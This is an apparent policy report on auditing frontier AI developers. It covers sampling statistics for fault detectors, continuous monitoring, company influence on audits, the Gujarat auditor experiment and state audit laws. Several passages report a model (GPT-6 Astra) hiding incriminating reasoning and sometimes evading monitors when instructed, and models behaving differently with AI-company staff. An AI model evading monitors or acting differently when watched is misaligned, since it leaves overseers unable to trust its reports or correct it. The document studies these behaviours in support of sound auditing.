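The estimate is close to the true figure of ten, but it is based on only three faults, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 25. This means the detector could be catching anywhere from 78% to 97% of the faults. Smaller checks are much less informative.

| Unflagged environments checked | Chance of finding at least one of the ten missed faults | Most missed faults still compatible with finding none |
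|---|---|---|
| 300 | 27% | 95 |
| 1,000 | 66% | 27 |
| 3,000 | 98% | 8 |

Finding no faults in 300 unflagged environments does not show that the detector is reliable. The other unflagged environments could still contain 95 missed faults, and a detector that found 90 faults and missed 95 would be catching fewer than half.

Planting faults is an easier way to measure the detector than a random check. If the auditor plants 100 faults and the detector finds 90, it probably catches about 90% of faults like those. A random check can find kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant, but its accuracy depends on the person doing the checking. If that person recognises only half of the faulty environments, the true number of misses is about twice the estimate.

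Even a good detector can leave doubt about a single run. Suppose the 10,000 environments belong to 40 runs, with 250 in each, and the ten missed faults are scattered at random. About nine of the 40 runs would contain a missed fault. The company could truthfully report that it had found 90% of its faults, but a customer asking about one run would still have reason to want more evidence.

OpenAI uses a random check of this kind to monitor AI agents. Software first screens the agents' activity, and a random 5% of what passes gets further review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*. In the invented example, checking 5% of the unflagged environments would find at least one of the ten missed faults only 40% of the time, but a busy monitoring system handles far more activity, so 5% can give a good estimate of how much the first screen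 misses. The check measures only those misses. The largest reinforcement-learning runs and the company's internal coding agents skip that screen and go straight to an AI reviewer, so measuring what the reviewer misses would need a separate check.

### Continuous monitoring

Continuous monitoring can find a lapse while there is still time to stop the project, whereas a search of old runs may find it only after people have been using the model for months. The monitoring is usually meant to detect misbehaviour by the model, but auditors can also use its logs to check whether staff did what the company promised.

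OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring did not cover all training and use of models with tools. The company had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. In April, Anthropic's monitoring left out reinforcement learning and most evaluations. Both companies could therefore accurately say that they used monitoring, even though it did not cover some of their projects.

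Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alarms, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

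The 30-minute rule would suit a full-population test. For every alarm of this kind, software could compare when staff were paged with when they dismissed the alarm or paused the work. An auditor could then read the slowest cases and a random selection of the dismissals. This would show how people responded to all the alarms in a year, which interviews could not establish.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported monitoring across most internal and external deployment settings, including every internal deployment with tools. This is the company's own account. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood Research tested the system as it stood on and before 21 July, so their findings do not show how well the expanded version works.

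Repeated testing needs different statistics from a single audit. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm may be acceptable once, but an auditor who runs it every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm if the weekly results are independent (1 − 0.95^52). Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but also makes real faults harder to detect.

In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) propose that auditors set measurable limits for a deployed system and keep estimating the risk that it has broken them as its users and surroundings change. They recognise that safety often lacks an agreed definition to measure against, and give the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts. ProPublica, a news organisation, found it unfair to Black defendants because of its false alarms. The tool's developer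 replied that it was fair by another definition, under which a risk score should mean the same thing for each group. Measuring more often would not have settled that argument. The grader rule is easier to monitor because people can agree in advance on what would break it.

### Checks after a change

Some checks need to run only after a particular event. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattack capability, so it extended required monitoring to all of the model's tool use, including use outside training and evaluation. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused research-cluster workloads that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. People then reviewed every paused workload individually to decide which could resume.

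Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The company has also moved towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, but the company was still working on a framework to make this a rule. In November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, though this does not establish that every run now has one.

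| What sets off the check | What the check involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A serious incident | Review each paused workload before it resumes | Used by OpenAI in 2026 |
| A finding that a model may be more dangerous | Extend monitoring to more of its uses | Used by OpenAI in 2026 |
| A model is ready for staff to use | Run an evaluation that can block its use | Used by OpenAI for Astra |
| A frontier training run is about to continue | Require a written safety case | Introduced by OpenAI, with unclear coverage |
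| Someone changes a run's configuration | Test the affected safeguard again | No known public example |
| A large job appears in the compute records | Match it to a listed project and its safety checks | No known public example |
| An assumption behind an audit fails | Withdraw the conclusion until someone repeats the test | Proposed by Brundage and colleagues |

Matching compute records to safety checks would be especially useful, because a scan would otherwise miss unreported runs. If each large job needed a project number before it could start, software could list every job whose project had no completed check. The auditor would have to make sure that staff could not avoid this requirement by splitting a large run into small jobs.

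An audit's conclusions about a safeguard can become outdated even when the safeguard itself has not changed. OpenAI found that Astra could control its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. An audit that had measured a monitor's catch rate on Sol would therefore need repeating for Astra.

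The same finding makes counts of flags harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI cites this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, and its other tests support that conclusion. But Astra would also receive half as many flags if both models misbehaved equally often and the monitor caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 45% of Astra's. Checking unflagged tasks would help to distinguish the two explanations, provided that the reviewer could see more than the monitor did.

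An audit conclusion should therefore state the conditions it depends on. For Company A, it might cover only the graders in use on 1 June and lapse as soon as the company adds another or the detector catches fewer than 80% of planted faults. Software can check for both events automatically.

### What software cannot find

A scan covers only the faults that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use. Running the old evaluations on every project would not have revealed those failures.

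The grader rule has the same limit. A model can still inherit bad reasoning habits from an older model, and training on answers alone can change the reasoning even if no grader reads it. Redwood Research thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, and warns against focusing too much on the rule. A run could pass a perfect scan for graded reasoning even though its reasoning was still a poor guide to the model's intentions.

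Experts disagree about how much random checks can help with unknown faults. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that they are watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling interactions at random does not reveal new problems before they happen. Steinhardt is right about prevention, but a random check can still find a new kind of fault after its first few occurrences, which is better than waiting for an accident.

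Transluce also found that models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user appears to be. Their answers tended to be more cautious with staff of AI companies, although the effects were small on average. This could mislead an auditor who tests a model's behaviour, but not one who searches grader inputs, because those inputs record what the company's code did.

The company usually builds the scan and runs it on its own records. An auditor can rely less on the company by choosing the planted faults, drawing the random sample and running the scan on a copy of the original records. These steps don't help if the company never kept the records.

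Safeguards that depend on judgement are the hardest to test. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and its Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision. Software could confirm that a review took place before every move, but not whether the reviewers understood the evidence or felt free to refuse. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He exaggerates, since software can search a million documents for a specific fault, but he is right about decisions to release a model. For those, the auditor would learn more by picking one approval and asking each reviewer separately what would have made them refuse.

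## How an audited company can influence the result

When an auditor interviews Company A's reviewers about what would have made them refuse a release, the company has usually suggested whom to interview, and the date was agreed weeks earlier. This can influence the result even if the company isn't hiding anything. A manager may offer the best-documented training run because it is the easiest to explain, and staff may tidy their files because visitors are coming. The auditor then sees a run that is better than the others, and a rating that treats it as typical will be too high.

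| What the company influences | Sign that it is affecting the result | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Staff edit records soon after the auditor names the projects | Copy every project's records before naming any |
| Choice of projects | Projects drop out of the sample without a written reason | Draw at random and publish every substitution |
| Choice of interviewees | The auditor meets only managers, or several people use the same phrases | Draw names from staff assignments, including people who have left the project |
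| Records prepared for the audit | Summaries and slides take the place of logs | Take originals from the systems that produced them |
| Access and publication | Requests go unanswered, or findings vanish between draft and final version | Agree terms first, and publish the number of refusals and redactions |
| Choice of auditor | The company replaces an auditor after a bad report | Let somebody else assign or approve the auditor |
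| Payment | The fee is too low to cover the tests | Pay a fixed fee from a common fund |

### What a month's notice can change

Advance notice of an audit matters most for things that people can change quickly. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified to SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Weeks later, in 2012, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. A manager can unlock a door for an audit, but bars on a window are harder to hide, so notice alone probably doesn't explain why the factory passed.

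Some evidence about a finished training run is hard to change, such as the configuration the cluster saved when the job started. Sign-offs and risk assessments are easier to add afterwards. A company can also assign more people to respond to its alarms during the week of an auditor's visit.

Suppose the auditor names seven of Company A's 40 projects and gives a month's notice, as CMMI does (its appraisers can also reject two samples). The auditor later finds from edit logs that staff changed the safety records of six of the seven projects, but of only three of the other 33. If the edits were unrelated to the selection, an overlap this large would occur about once in 7,000 audits, so the notice almost certainly prompted them. The auditor still has to read the edits to learn whether staff filed a document that already existed or wrote a new one for the audit.

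It is better for the auditor to copy the records of all 40 projects on the first day and name the seven sampled projects afterwards. Company A still knows when the auditor is coming and has time to arrange access, but it can't focus its preparations on those seven.

Original records can still describe procedures that staff don't follow, which is the decoupling researchers suspected at some certified factories. Interviews can expose this if the auditor chooses whom to meet. Suppose 30 people worked on one run, and three of them know that somebody switched off the automatic check for a weekend. If the auditor picks six people at random, they will include at least one of those three half the time. A manager picking the six may leave out all three, even without knowing about the weekend, because managers tend to suggest senior people who describe the project well.

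After the auditor has finished, a company can also influence what readers learn. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from their pilot last summer, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Redactions can protect real secrets, and readers can allow for them if the auditor declares them. But the rules of METR's four-company pilot let a company withdraw without anyone knowing, which readers can't allow for.

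### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards looked strict on paper, since an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports.

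Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to new rules. These plants had to use a randomly chosen auditor, whom a central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900 at the time) whatever the findings. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.

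In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Late that year, Duflo and her co-authors also ordered back-checks at a sample of plants still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors' reports were often false. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for suspended particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors probably skipped some measurements.

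The next table covers all the pollutants. The last row assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as too high. If they sometimes did, the share of false passes was larger.

| Late in the second year | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |
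| Auditors' passes that were false | 34% | 8% |

A regulator who believed a report that a plant had passed would have been wrong about a third of the time under the old rules and about one time in 12 under the new ones. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

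Advance notice cannot explain most of the false passes either. All the plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checks would happen, so some may have run more cleanly for the audit. But plants still had advance notice under the new rules, which removed about four-fifths of the gap between audit and back-check results.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain why more accurate reports changed behaviour mainly at the dirtiest plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where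 it was just above.

The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They also introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show which rule had the largest effect. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect. The two-year experiment may also have been too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding.

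Rechecking a fifth of the readings can deter an auditor who has many clients. If each plant has a one-in-five chance of a recheck, an auditor who falsifies results at ten plants has an 89% chance of a recheck at at least one of them. With two plants, the chance is 36%. An AI auditor may examine only one or two large training runs in a year, so a second team should repeat a random selection of the tests on every run.

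### What changes the number of violations that auditors record

Payment had a much smaller effect among factories that supply international brands. Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions that one large auditing firm conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. They compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as industry, do not distort the results.

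| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| At least one auditor had inspected the factory before | 4% fewer |
| Women and men on the team, compared with men only | 7% more |
| Women only, compared with men only | 6% more |
| The best-trained auditor had taken seven more courses | About one more |
| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

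More experienced teams also recorded more violations, although each extra year of experience added fewer than the one before. A postgraduate degree made no clear difference, so training in auditing seems to matter more than general education.

Nobody measured the true number of violations at these factories, so a low count could mean either that the auditor was lenient or that the factory had fewer violations at the time. Leniency is the more likely explanation for the effect of payment, because the buyers nearly always decided who paid, and the auditing firm said that this decision didn't depend on a factory's record. The difference from Gujarat is not surprising, because the Gujarat reform changed several things at once and a large international firm has more reputation to lose than a small local one.

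The result for returning auditors supports rotating them, but auditors new to an AI developer have a lot of code to learn. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where that learning takes a lot of effort. Short and her co-authors' result doesn't support the compromise of keeping one experienced person on an otherwise new team, because they counted a team as returning if even one member had been there before.

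Some critics think better-paid and better-chosen auditors would still miss too much. ReStructure Lab's *Social Auditing and Ethical Certification* (2022) discusses a pool of auditors whom companies do not pay directly, but argues that checks led by workers are more promising. Workers see the factory every day, not just during a brief audit. Engineers at an AI developer have the same advantage, but it helps an auditor only if they can speak to the auditor safely.

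### Who pays and approves evaluators of AI developers

A developer that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays its certifier, much as Gujarat's plants did with their auditors, although an accreditation body supervises the certifier. METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still depends on the companies because it can't examine their internal systems without permission. A company that dislikes one report can refuse access for the next, which has much the same effect as hiring a different auditor.

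The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's management, has the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers. It gained this power in version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the company's published list of changes. This should make it harder for Anthropic to pick reviewers because they are lenient. A random draw would still be a stronger safeguard, because Anthropic proposes the names. The Trust could judge them better if it also saw whom Anthropic had considered and rejected.

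Choosing auditors at random, as Gujarat's scheme did, would be hard at present because only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the market when its scheme began, and more of them volunteered than it needed. Until more organisations can do this work for AI, an outside body could approve the developer's choice of auditor, and a second organisation could recheck the work. Developers could pay for both through a common fund, at a fee that covers the tests.

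Staff also need a way to report a project that departs from the rules. Anthropic's policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy forbids retaliation. In February 2026 the company added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Informal questions are useful because an engineer who finds the chain of thought in a grader's input may not know whether an exemption covers it. An auditor should ask to see these questions, with names removed, because the questions may point to projects that nobody has formally reported. Employees are also allowed to discuss most subjects with the METR staff inside Anthropic.

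### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries NPR's report, Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

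Wang said she was given a different reason for her dismissal, her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. All three called the reasons they were given pretexts and said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers.

OpenAI denies this. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also shared an internal memo with NPR that says, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators. It did not explain the reasons for the dismissals in more detail (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over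 AI risks*, 2026). METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

The dismissals followed an investigation into a leak. In September, the news site The Information had reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique and revealed less of its thinking. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's security staff then examined the researchers' phones and found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt. METR had contracted Greenblatt, an outside researcher, to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. OpenAI said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

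The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. OpenAI may have been responding to a genuine breach, and the dismissals may still have left other employees unsure what they can safely tell an auditor. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders, but he is a party to the dispute, and there is no independent survey of OpenAI's staff. The researchers also feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. That has not happened, since METR was among the four organisations whose agreements OpenAI announced in November.

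Employees' fear of speaking openly can change an audit's result, whether or not the company meant to frighten them. At Company A, six random interviews had a 50% chance of including someone who knew that the automatic check had been off for a weekend. If each person who knew had only a 50% chance of mentioning it, the auditor's chance of hearing about it would fall to 27%.

Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. The rules could list forbidden subjects and let employees discuss anything else without asking permission. They could also require a channel that keeps every message, so that an employee accused of a leak could show what they had sent. But employees will be less frank if their managers can read the messages. A third party could hold the record instead and open it only if somebody alleges a leak.

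### Cooperation and surprise

There is a strong case for auditors to cooperate with the companies they audit. METR could read the companies' raw chains of thought because the companies agreed to provide them. An auditor who arrived at Company A without warning would not know which system held the grader inputs, and employees who suspected a trap would probably answer only what they had to. The supply-chain audits also suggest that surprise helps little, since unannounced visits found only about 3% more violations, a difference that could be due to chance. But this is an average over all the violations counted, so surprise might still help auditors find a few serious ones that are easy to hide.

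In Gujarat, everybody knew that one in five readings would be back-checked, but not which ones. An AI auditor can likewise agree on the method with the company and keep only the selection secret until the last moment.

Countermeasures harm cooperation least when they apply to every company under a rule agreed in advance, because then no company need feel accused. Copying all the records first, naming the sample late, drawing interviewees at random and publishing the number of refusals all meet that condition. Back-checks should be even easier for companies to accept, because they test the auditor. Unannounced site visits and secret approaches to staff would quickly damage the relationship, so an auditor should keep them for cases with specific evidence of concealment, such as logs deleted after the audit was announced.

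## How to report the result so that it can be applied to a project

An auditor can pick the right projects, test them properly and still publish a result that is no help to somebody who depends on one of them. Suppose an auditor examines all ten of Company A's large training runs and six of its 30 routine updates, then publishes one line:

> Company A's safety management is strong: 90% of its projects follow the company's safeguards.

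The figure is a fair estimate. Six of the ten large runs followed both of the safeguards that the auditor tested, and so did all six updates that the auditor checked. Weighting each group by its size gives 36 projects out of 40, or 90%. Without weighting, the result would be 12 out of 16, or 75%, and a reader cannot tell which method the auditor used. But a customer whose product runs on the model from run 7 has no way to learn that run 7 was the worst project the auditor saw.

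### One audit reported in two ways

Here is the same invented audit in a form that readers can apply to a project:

> On 1 June, Company A had 40 projects under way or in use: ten large training runs and 30 routine updates. The auditor compared this list with the company's compute records and could not account for 2% of the chip hours. The auditor then examined all ten large runs and six updates drawn at random. The testing rule forbids staff to use a model until it has passed a safety test. All six updates complied, as did every large run except 2, 5, 7 and 9. The worst was run 7, where 400 staff used the model for 19 days before the test. As many as ten of the 24 updates that the auditor did not examine could also have broken this rule (95% confidence). The grader rule forbids graders to see the chain of thought. Software searched the records of all 40 projects and found one exposure, in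 run 7, but run 9 has no records for its last three weeks, so the auditor does not know whether it complied then. The auditor did not test whether the company's monitors would catch an agent that was working against its instructions. These conclusions do not cover projects that began after 1 June. They lapse for any model that the company retrains, and the conclusion on graders lapses if the company changes its scoring code. All of them expire on 1 December.

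| Reader's question | Answer from the one-line rating | Answer from the full statement |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff use run 7's model before it passed the test? | Probably not | Yes, for 19 days |
| Did run 3 follow both rules? | Probably | Yes |
| Did an update that the auditor didn't examine follow the testing rule? | Probably | Unknown, though all six examined updates did |
| Would a monitor catch a misbehaving agent? | Presumably, if safety management is strong | The auditor did not test this |
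| Does the result cover a run that began in August? | Unclear | No |

Customers can use the full statement only if they know which project their model came from. Company A could tell each customer which training run and updates produced the model it sells them, and the auditor could number the projects instead of naming them to protect trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted copy to everyone else. The numbered results should mostly remain after redaction because they reveal little about how the company trains its models.

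Brundage and colleagues also want audit reports to have a standard structure that covers scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. An auditor could complete all five parts without giving the result for any individual project, so a standard should explicitly require project-level results.

Readers also need to know how much time and access the auditor had. Several evaluation organisations disclose this under a voluntary standard called AEF-1. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the disclosure from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology. SecureBio got four business days with Astra before its release, instead of the five OpenAI had agreed to. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A reader who didn't know how little time SecureBio had would probably trust the evaluation too much.

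Outsiders cannot easily tell when a conclusion has stopped applying, because a customer cannot see when Company A changes its scoring code. The company should therefore agree to announce such changes. If it forgets to, the fixed end date still limits how long readers rely on an outdated conclusion.

### Four ways to combine the results

Many readers will still want a summary, and the auditor's choice of summary can change which company looks better. The invented Companies C and D each have ten projects of 20 steps. Every project at Company C skips two steps, while one project at Company D skips all 20 and the others skip none.

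| Invented figures | Company C | Company D |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of steps carried out | 90% | 90% |
| Minimum, meaning the worst project's share | 90% | 0% |
| Projects that pass if the pass mark is 20 steps | 0% | 90% |
| Projects that pass if the pass mark is 18 steps | 100% | 90% |

The average does not distinguish the two companies, but Company C has the higher minimum. Company D has the larger share of passing projects if the pass mark is 20 steps, and Company C does if it is 18. Anyone who sets the pass mark after seeing the results can choose the winner, so the auditor should set it beforehand.

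Another option is to rate the company's rules and its projects' conduct separately. Each method hides something and gives companies a different incentive.

| Method | What it hides | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Average | One very bad project among many good ones | Fixing whatever is cheapest to fix, and adding easy projects |
| Minimum | How all the other projects did | Fixing the worst project, but also letting the auditor see fewer projects |
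| Share of projects passing | How badly the failing projects failed | Getting near misses over the pass mark |
| Separate ratings for rules and conduct | Differences between projects, if conduct gets a single figure | Writing good rules and keeping them |

Company A could raise its compliance rate from 90% to 95% without making any large run safer. If it carried out 40 more routine updates that all followed the rules, 76 of its 80 projects would comply. Reporting large runs and routine updates separately removes the incentive to do this.

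Reporting the lowest result is attractive for safety because one bad project can do great harm, but it works well only when the auditor has examined every project in the group, as with Company A's large runs. Adding projects to a sample can lower the lowest result but never raise it, so a thorough audit tends to produce a worse rating than a brief one. If an auditor examines three of Company D's ten projects at random, the lowest result is 100% in seven audits out of ten.

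Separate ratings for rules and conduct prevent a company from improving its compliance by promising less. If a company replaces "we will pause" with "we may consider pausing", its projects will keep the rule much more easily, but its rating for rules should fall. A customer can also see from the two ratings whether the rules or the conduct need fixing. On the chain of thought, Anthropic and OpenAI would both have earned a good mark for the rule and a poor one for conduct in the affected runs. A combined grade would have ranked them equal to a company that consistently followed a mediocre rule.

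For a reader interested in one project, the best short report probably gives a rating for the rules, the number of large runs that followed them, and the worst result among all the large runs. For Company A, the last two would be "six of ten" and "400 staff used an untested model for 19 days", which makes the report only slightly longer than the one-line rating.

### The case for a single grade

A customer choosing between nine developers can't easily compare nine detailed statements, especially if each auditor tested different safeguards. Assessors who give a single grade have to put every company on the same scale. The grade can also make a good choice more likely for a customer who has to pick a supplier before knowing which of its projects will matter.

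A grade also puts more pressure on a company than a long report does, because board members and journalists understand a C+ immediately and the company can't quote only the most flattering paragraph. Readers of a detailed report may also miss what they need. For example, the warning about sandboxes in Anthropic's April risk report is easy to miss.

These are good reasons to publish a grade, but not to publish it alone. Companies under pressure improve whatever the grade measures, so a company graded mainly on its documents will write better documents. A company should also be denied the top grade if the auditor discovers a serious failure in a large run that the company missed or hid. Company A could then be rated "strong" only if its own staff had already found and reported what happened in run 7. Failures that a company finds and reports itself should not trigger this rule, because that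 would punish companies for looking hard and admitting what they find.

### What the rules ask auditors to judge

Governments have started to require or encourage outside audits of AI developers. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls Illinois the first state to require such audits of frontier developers. In September, California added two laws on auditors, *AB 1405* (2026) and *SB 813*. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

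| Rules | Is an outside audit compulsory? | What the auditor judges, or what the developer must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | "compliance with the requirements of this Section" |
| California SB 53 | No | A published safety framework for the developer's frontier models |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Controls "implemented for an AI system or model" |
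| California SB 813 | No | "the risks posed by an AI system or model" |
| New York RAISE Act | No | The developer's own account of its risks |
| EU Code of Practice | No, the code is voluntary | A framework for the company and a report on each model |
| White House Accord | No, it is a pledge | Whether controls "are operating as intended" |

The Illinois audit is an audit of the company. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor has to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on safety frameworks, which is close to a one-line rating. (The quotations come from the engrossed bill, a version that predates the signed Act. Levi and colleagues' summary of the signed Act agrees with it on the main points.)

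Individual projects can still affect the result, because the section requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework. A training run that violates the framework is therefore a breach by the company, and the auditor must describe it if it is a material deviation. But the Act does not require a project list, a minimum sample or results for each project, so an auditor could examine two runs out of ten and conclude that the company had substantially complied.

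The developer also has some control over what counts as a breach. The Act lists topics that the framework must cover, including internal use of models and the security of unreleased models, but the developer writes the commitments. If the developer omits its rule on chains of thought from the framework, a run that breaks the rule may not count as a breach.

AB 1405 lists what an auditor's report must contain when the audit concerns compliance with state law. These requirements are closer than Illinois's to what a reader interested in one project would want.

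| Part of the full statement | Required by Illinois SB 315? | Required by California AB 1405? |
|---|---|---|
| Project list and its date | No | No, only the audit's scope |
| How the auditor chose projects | Partly, under "methodology" | Only if needed to support the results |
| Safeguards tested in each project | Partly, as "the nature of the information reviewed" | Only for the company as a whole |
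| Worst result | If it is a material deviation | If the auditor identifies it as a deficiency |
| Doubt about projects not examined | No | Yes, as matters "not assessed" and gaps in the evidence |
| Changes that end the conclusion | No | No |

AB 1405 only requires the auditor to give the report to the company. In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe in general terms what it removed and why. The Illinois list of contents doesn't prevent an auditor from adding the missing parts, so a developer that wanted a more useful report could ask for one.

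Large developers will have to send Illinois officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain these summaries through freedom-of-information requests. The Act also requires a public report on each new model at release, but the developer writes it. The report covers the developer's risk assessments and how far outsiders were involved.

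SB 813 comes closer to assessing individual projects. It creates approved assessors, called independent verification organisations, with expertise in the risks of a particular system or model. According to Senator McNerney's office, the law takes effect on 1 January, and the state has until the start of 2028 to set the criteria for approval. Those criteria refer to a system or model "in operation", so assessors may pay little attention to a training run that never led to a release.

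Developers don't have to use these assessors. One incentive is that a court can treat an audit that followed an approved standard as relevant, though not conclusive, if someone sues over harm from an AI system. An audit of the system that caused the harm would presumably count for more than a general one.

California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on developers to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, supports this approach but concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups New York's RAISE Act with SB 53 as laws under which developers assess and disclose their own risks. Morrison Foerster's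 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither law requires the yearly independent audit that Illinois requires.

Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories write a safety framework for the company and a separate report for each model that poses a systemic risk. This structure is better for a reader interested in one model, although the developer writes both documents. NPR notes that the AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them.

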